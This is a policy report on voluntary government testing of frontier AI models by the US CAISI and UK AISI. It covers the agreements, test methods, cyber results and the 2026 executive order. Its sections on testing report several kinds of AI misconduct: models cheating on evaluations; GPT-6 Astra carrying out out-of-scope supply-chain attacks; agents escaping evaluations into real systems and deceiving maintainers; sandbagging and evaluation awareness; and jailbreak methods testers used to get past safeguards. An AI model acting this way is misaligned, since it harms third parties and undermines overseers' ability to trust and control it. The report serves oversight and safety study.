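# Voluntary government testing of advanced AI before release: effects on trust, innovation and competitiveness

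## Background: what is tested, by whom, and under which agreements

In voluntary government testing of AI, a company that builds an advanced AI model lets a government body examine it, usually before public release, though no law requires this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the United Kingdom do most of this testing. UK AISI began such tests in the winter of 2023–24. CAISI, then under another name, signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Both governments have presented the practice as good for safety and business. Some critics think it will slow the technology down, while others think it is too weak to matter.

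### What counts as a test before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now.

Pre-deployment testing means that someone outside the developer tests a model before its public release. Both government bodies also test models after release. For instance, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page by NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so a tester needs no agreement with Z.ai. Most of the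 leading American models stay on their developers' computers, so a tester has to ask the developer for access before release.

Developers often release a model in stages rather than on a single day. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public because the company feared it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI had access and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A successor, Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September only to approved partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A test done after such a limited launch still counts as pre-deployment testing under the definition above, even though some outsiders already use the model.

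Government testers run two main kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. A commercial model will normally refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the model's safeguards and record how hard it was.

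In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported results from both capability and safeguard tests. In the capability tests, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. In the safeguard tests, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, though the testers could still bypass the protections of every system they tried in some way. The models had become more useful to attackers but also harder for them to use, so when a company announces that a government has tested its model,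 it matters a good deal which kind of test it means.

### The testing bodies and their powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

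UK AISI is slightly older. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) recounts that the British government set it up around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, building on a taskforce that had worked since April. Ministers presented the plan to Parliament that month in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). "Safety" became "Security" in the name in February 2025. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the institute's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. UK AISI tests models before and after launch, advises policymakers and does its own research. Its research agenda is wider than CAISI's list of security risks and includes whether people can keep control of a system whose aims have drifted from theirs, and how AI systems might sway people's views.

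Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the crash data and sets national safety standards. Neither AI body has comparable authority, and three gaps in their powers matter for the rest of this report.

The first gap is access to models. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). CAISI also works through voluntary agreements.

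Neither body can require changes to a model. CAISI passes on its findings, and NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements".

Neither can block a release. When UK AISI started testing, techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members that the institute was not a regulator and did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The institute called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight".

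In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, though it did give access to American testers. ITPro reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*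 quotes him as adding that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

CAISI cannot stop a release, but American developers that deal with CAISI know that the government has other means of pressure. Business Standard noted that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

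### The agreements, from July 2023 to May 2026

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first written promises at the White House on 21 July 2023, as voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They committed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. They did not promise to let the government test their models, and no American institute yet existed that could have done so.

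Government's role as a tester began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new frontier models before and after release. The agreement was a statement of intent and set no procedure or timetable for any particular model. In a progress report of 5 February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. It signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and the two had carried out several joint testing exercises by the time AISI published *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

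A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, including firms from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would treat a model's risks as intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The wording on outside testing is looser. The companies promised to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and named their home governments among the possible evaluators, so a signatory could keep this promise without giving any government early access.

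The agreements of 29 August 2024 were memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed with the US institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute was to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that withdrew would break its word and might damage its relations with Washington, but it would not breach an enforceable contract.

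On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. According to NIST, the agreements also give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition", a purpose absent from the 2024 announcement.

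CAISI reported on the same day that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may also include work on models already on the market, because NIST's preceding sentence mentions both evaluation before public availability and "post-deployment assessment and other research". NIST did not list the models or break the number down. People often cite the figure as a count of pre-deployment tests, which NIST's wording doesn't quite support.

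The US order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for government access to some models before release. In the White House Accord that September, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

### Comparable schemes elsewhere

Many governments have created similar institutes, but far fewer have obtained early access to models. Such bodies now exist in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 and has used it largely to write guidance on how to evaluate AI systems. Singapore's government instead offers AI Verify, a voluntary framework and toolkit from 2022 that companies use to test their own systems against published principles. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange information on frontier capabilities and testing practice with UK AISI, according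 to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing binding obligations on developers. Narayan has claimed that Britain is the only country outside the United States with early access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He is a minister describing his own scheme, but the case of Mythos is consistent with his claim. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, The Star reported.

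### The rival claims

Ministers have argued for testing largely in economic terms. They expect outside scientists to find flaws that the developer missed, and the developer to repair them. Knowing this, businesses and the public would have more reason to trust the product and would use it more, and wider use would bring growth. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, argued that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). His department, DSIT, went further in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promising that the institute would raise public confidence and drive uptake across the economy. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, who then directed the US institute, similarly called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".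 Any step from testing to growth could fail. For instance, people may never hear about the tests, or may hear mainly about the flaws.

Others expect testing to hold developers back. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in 2023, critics argued that it risked slowing innovation or duplicating companies' own work, Eastern Eye later reported. One worry is that a test can delay a release and occupy the developer's skilled staff. Another is that voluntary testing may become mandatory a few years later, and companies that expect this may drop projects or move them abroad. Narayan gave the second worry some support in 2026, when he said that Britain could introduce binding regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public adequately.

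A third group wants that regulation now. Sunak had defended the institute on the ground that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". These critics agree, but doubt that the institute changes much if it needs a company's permission to test its models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a strong version of the case, calling for a law that would prohibit the pursuit of AI smarter than humans, with UK AISI as a possible regulator. It also cites the Labour government's manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Critics who don't want a prohibition can still object that a test with no sanction behind it gives the public little reason for confidence. At the end of November 2026, the British government was still seeking voluntary cooperation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham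 called on the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports.

Both sets of critics could be right, because a test could delay a release by several weeks without giving the public better grounds for trusting the model. Those who call voluntary testing too weak mostly accept the ministers' premise that trust leads to use, but they doubt that a tester can create trust if the company can turn it away.

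## How a government test works and what it can show

What a government test can show depends largely on choices the developer and the tester make before it starts. They decide which version of the model the testers receive, which of its protections stay on, and how much time and computing power the testing gets. A figure such as "3 out of 10 attempts" means little to readers who don't know what was decided.

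### From access agreement to release

Agreements to give testers access can differ widely in what they provide. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the model and lets them retrain it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little technical information, which makes it hard to tell whether a weak answer reflects weak ability.

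The developer next gives the testers a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the one customers later use. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, a newer checkpoint with the same name finished it in 6 of 10 and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By contrast, when UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports.

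The developer and tester also agree on which protections to remove. A commercial model usually has several. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content), and bans accounts that keep triggering them. Anthropic has given government testers versions with none, some and all of its protections, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Results from an unprotected model show what it is able to do, but not what an ordinary customer could get the product to do.

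Testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, a private tester, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest outside assessments last more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can write tasks suited to the particular model, fix broken ones and repeat surprising results. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

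Computing power limits a test in much the same way. A model works through a long task by producing text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and the tester caps how many it can produce. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and the model was still making progress when it reached the cap. UK AISI later found that raising such caps changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Results also depend on the tools the model is given, such as software that lets it run commands.

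Tests also differ in their setting. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow classified testing, in which government specialists can use secret knowledge of threats but outsiders cannot check the tasks. Testers also have to decide whether to connect the model to the internet. A connected model can look things up, as a real attacker would, but it can also reach real people and systems, which became a serious problem in the summer of 2026.

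When testers find a weakness, they report it to the developer, who decides what to change and may send back a new version for more testing. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week during their work together in 2025, and Anthropic has described daily contact with government testers at critical moments. The developer also decides whether to release the model. OpenAI dropped the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

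### What testers reported in 2025 and what the companies fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest public accounts of repairs on 12 September 2025, when each described about a year of work with both governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI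 reporting it.

This is probably the best-known success of government testing, but CAISI found the flaws by attacking ChatGPT Agent after its release, when people could already use it. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI is closer to the usual picture of a government test. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. They had access to prototypes of the safeguards, models without guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that OpenAI uses to watch for misuse. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. Several flaws were in the product's configuration,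 which let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. Testers who examined only the model would have missed them.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that testers got some requests past an early version by falsely claiming human review. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack hid harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned the safeguard's architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Testers made these and other findings both before and after deployment, and Anthropic does not say how many came before.

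The two companies' accounts are good evidence that government testers found real weaknesses and that developers fixed them. The descriptions are specific, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. However, both companies have an interest in looking careful, and NIST referred readers to the companies' own posts for details of the improvements. Neither company estimated how many of these weaknesses its own staff, or the outsiders it pays to report bugs, would have found anyway.

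### Showing that a model can do something

People use tests to conclude that a model can do something dangerous, that it cannot, or that its safeguards hold. The first conclusion is the easiest to support, because one genuine success by the model is enough.

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successes show that the model could complete the attack under those conditions, but ten attempts are too few to establish how reliably. By a standard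 statistical calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

The institute also uses 95 narrower tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. UK AISI's earlier post on Mythos Preview put its success rate at that level at 73 per cent. The gap of less than three points between the models is too small to rank them, because Mythos Preview's own figure differs by more than four points between the two publications.

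By December 2026 UK AISI had a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with modern security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it in every completed run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

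| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
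| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A success can mislead if the model reached it by a route the testers did not intend. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it breaks an explicit ban or steps outside the limits of the task to succeed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. A tester who counts only final results would credit the model with a skill it may not have used, so someone has to read the record of each run. Testers can also make mistakes. A configuration error in Zero Energy let both Astra models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The models still had no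 login credentials and had to find their own way to full control, but the test did not show that they could have entered the network from outside.

The target may also be easier to attack than a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack, and the testers had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government post, states more generally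 that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics go further, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating test scores as forecasts of damage, but a weaker objection to the scores themselves, because a released model has safeguards and an attacker must still get into a network and avoid its defenders.

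UK AISI's September 2026 result for GPT-6 Astra concerns conduct more than skill. UK AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security task when attacking something outside them might help. In a simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model still occasionally completed such attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning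 that the reply was probably automatic.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had reached a more reassuring view in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release. The company judged Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's tasks came from everyday work inside the company, while UK AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to look for a particular failure. UK AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so a more skilful model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to break the rules. The 29.2 per cent therefore applies to that scenario and is weak evidence of how often Astra misbehaves in general. UK AISI's test does show that Astra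 could complete such an attack without being asked to, which OpenAI's average would not have revealed.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

Policymakers often want to hear that a model cannot help build a weapon or bring down a power grid. This is the hardest conclusion to support, because a model can fail at a task for many reasons other than inability.

Testers can miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The testers would then record no successes, but an attacker could keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so many attackers could afford far more than ten attempts.

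The testers may also have stopped too early or used poor tools. UK AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. This caution applies even more when a model fails a test. Charnock and colleagues call a missed dangerous ability a false negative, and expect deeper access and more time to make false negatives rarer.

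A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. A newer version of the model solved the simulation a month later.

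The most troubling possibility is that a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". UK AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limit on its September result for GPT-6 Astra. Compared with how it would act in reality, a model might attack more freely if it takes the scene for a game, or behave better if it suspects an examiner.

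Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. Newer models may notice more. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that without a change of course future Astra models will always know when someone is testing them. That is a large extrapolation from two models, although the reported increase is consistent with it.

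One reply is that a model able to deceive testers may not do so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose, or sandbag, without detection, but largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors. Its other tests suggested that Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor. I find this only partly reassuring, because if testers cannot catch sandbagging they have ordered, their failure to catch any at other times is weak evidence that none took place.

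Others hope better access will help. Testers who can read a model's written reasoning can sometimes tell whether it is refusing a task or can't do it, and testers with white-box access can look inside the model or retrain it to bring out a hidden skill. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a staged contest between researchers. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its own reasoning text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that once a system can game its own evaluation, even full disclosure of its internals and training records no longer solves the problem. This is a hypothesis based on one analyst's reading of six cases.

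A tester can also use an easier task that every serious attack requires. If a model fails at it even with generous help, the model probably cannot carry out the attack. UK AISI published a template for these arguments from inability in November 2024. They worked better when models failed at basic hacking, and they are much harder to make about a model that passes about 70 per cent of expert-level tasks.

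Testers' most practical option is to make narrower claims, such as how one model compares with others. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Such a comparison can help an official judge whether a new model adds much to the danger from existing ones, though it doesn't establish that Kimi K3 is harmless. The comparison is reliable only if the testers brought out each model's abilities about equally well.

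### Whether safeguards hold

A safeguard test has an advantage over a test of inability because the testers can work under easier conditions than a real attacker. During UK AISI's testing in 2025, OpenAI switched off its account-banning system and let the testers read its monitors' reasoning. Some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. By the end, UK AISI judged that OpenAI's full set of protections had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

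If well-informed experts struggle to break a model's safeguards, most outsiders should struggle more. But the testers had a few months, and attackers can keep working for as long as the product exists. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A new model can also be easier to jailbreak than earlier ones. OpenAI observed weaker resistance to jailbreaks in GPT-6.2 Astra and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. A safeguard test is therefore useful as a measure of how much time, skill and access it took to break a particular version on a particular date, but it cannot show that the safeguards hold.

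### When models reached real systems before release

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, which is easy to overlook when a test is called "pre-deployment."

In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

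UK AISI then had its own incident during a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, CyberScoop reported. Agents tried to tamper with a real open-source software project and deceive its maintainers. The institute stressed that no model had escaped a closed environment, because the testers had deliberately provided internet access, which was then their standard practice. It could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, but called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

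The model versions that UK AISI tested were not on sale, SecurityBrief UK reported. A model with its protections removed can do damage during evaluation, even if it never reaches a customer. A government test in the last week before release comes too late to prevent such harm, and a careless test can cause it.

One response is to test earlier, before a developer's own staff use a model widely or connect it to outside systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced its own alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that a model as capable as Astra needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. Anthropic has given government testers access at various stages of development, and a UK AISI team has tested the monitors that companies use to watch their models internally.

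Earlier testing has drawbacks. Testers would have to repeat their work as the unfinished model changed, and more people would handle powerful models with few protections. It is also unclear whether an earlier government test would have prevented these incidents. Anthropic's resulted from a badly configured environment, and UK AISI's from a deliberate choice about internet access. Better containment would have addressed both more directly.

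UK AISI has since tightened internet access in its cyber evaluations and added live monitoring that can stop an agent when it goes out of scope. It is also reviewing its test designs so that containment does not depend on a model's restraint. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which makes a repeat of the July incident less likely but also removes resources a real attacker would have. A model's failure under these conditions is therefore even weaker evidence that it could not succeed outside the test.

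## What makes a scheme voluntary

A company can be legally free to refuse a government test and still lose a lot by refusing. It therefore helps to judge how voluntary a scheme is by what companies lose if they refuse. A scheme is fully voluntary if they lose only the benefits of taking part, and less voluntary the more they lose beyond that.

### Promises, contracts, pressure and law

Governments can get a company to cooperate in several ways, which differ in the consequences for a company that refuses, or that agrees and later backs out.

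| Means | Cost of refusing | Cost of backing out later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Some criticism | Embarrassment, lost goodwill | The White House commitments of July 2023 |
| Contract | Whatever the other side offered | A lawsuit | A nondisclosure agreement between a developer and a tester |
| Incentive | The reward | The reward | A rule that agencies buy only tested models |
| Threat of regulation | Perhaps a stricter law, for everyone | The same | Narayan's remark that Britain could introduce binding rules |
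| Informal pressure | Official displeasure, with unpredictable results | The same | A White House request backed by no stated penalty |
| Legal duty | Fines or a ban | No way to back out | The EU's AI Act |

The unenforceable memoranda of August 2024 count as promises here.

Incentives are harder to classify. The US government, a very large customer, could decide to buy only from developers that accept testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a blueprint for federal AI rules published by OpenAI includes a "procurement gate" of this general kind. A developer with large federal contracts would probably experience such a rule as a penalty, because refusing testing would lose it income it was counting on, while one that has never sold to the government would only miss an opportunity. Procurement rules can also affect companies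 that sell nothing to the government. California's certification scheme for AI vendors applies only to firms that supply the state, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, cites it as an example of how such standards can shape what the wider market expects.

A threat of regulation is unusual because it affects the whole industry. If one company refuses and Parliament or Congress responds with a law, the companies that cooperated have to obey it too. Each developer therefore has some reason to want the others to take part.

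The last two cost columns in the table can differ a great deal. For example, a company may be free to sign a contract and then be bound by it for years. Arguments about government testing are mostly about whether companies are free to join, and less often about whether they are free to leave. Companies are free to join and leave the American agreements.

### The June 2026 order

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which deals with new frontier models, places duties only on officials. It gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test of models' hacking ability and design a framework for early access. For developers, the section only lists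 things they "would be able to" do.

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, decides which models qualify. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in designing the process, through the Secretary of Commerce. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes the benchmark as one against which "industry may assess their models", which could give the false impression that companies classify their own models.

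Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, as Ropes & Gray point out. The public had no chance to comment on the criteria. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

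Developers of qualifying models may give the government access to them for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners" (section 3(b)(ii)). Trusted partners are the organisations chosen to receive a model early, and the word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first of them. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) reports this timing correctly, but *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) places the 30 days before "a full public release".

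The difference matters when a company releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March and used the full 30 days, its trusted partners would receive the model on 31 March and the public would get it later. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts or how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model qualifies. If the developer waited for that decision, the wait would add to the 30 days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The two readings would give nearly the same result only if a developer skipped the partner stage or made it very short.

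The order also protects the developer by making access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. These matter because a developer could lose much of its advantage if a copy of its frontier model were stolen. But the order leaves the terms open, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to study them before joining. Under Section 5(c), nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate contract or another law to sue.

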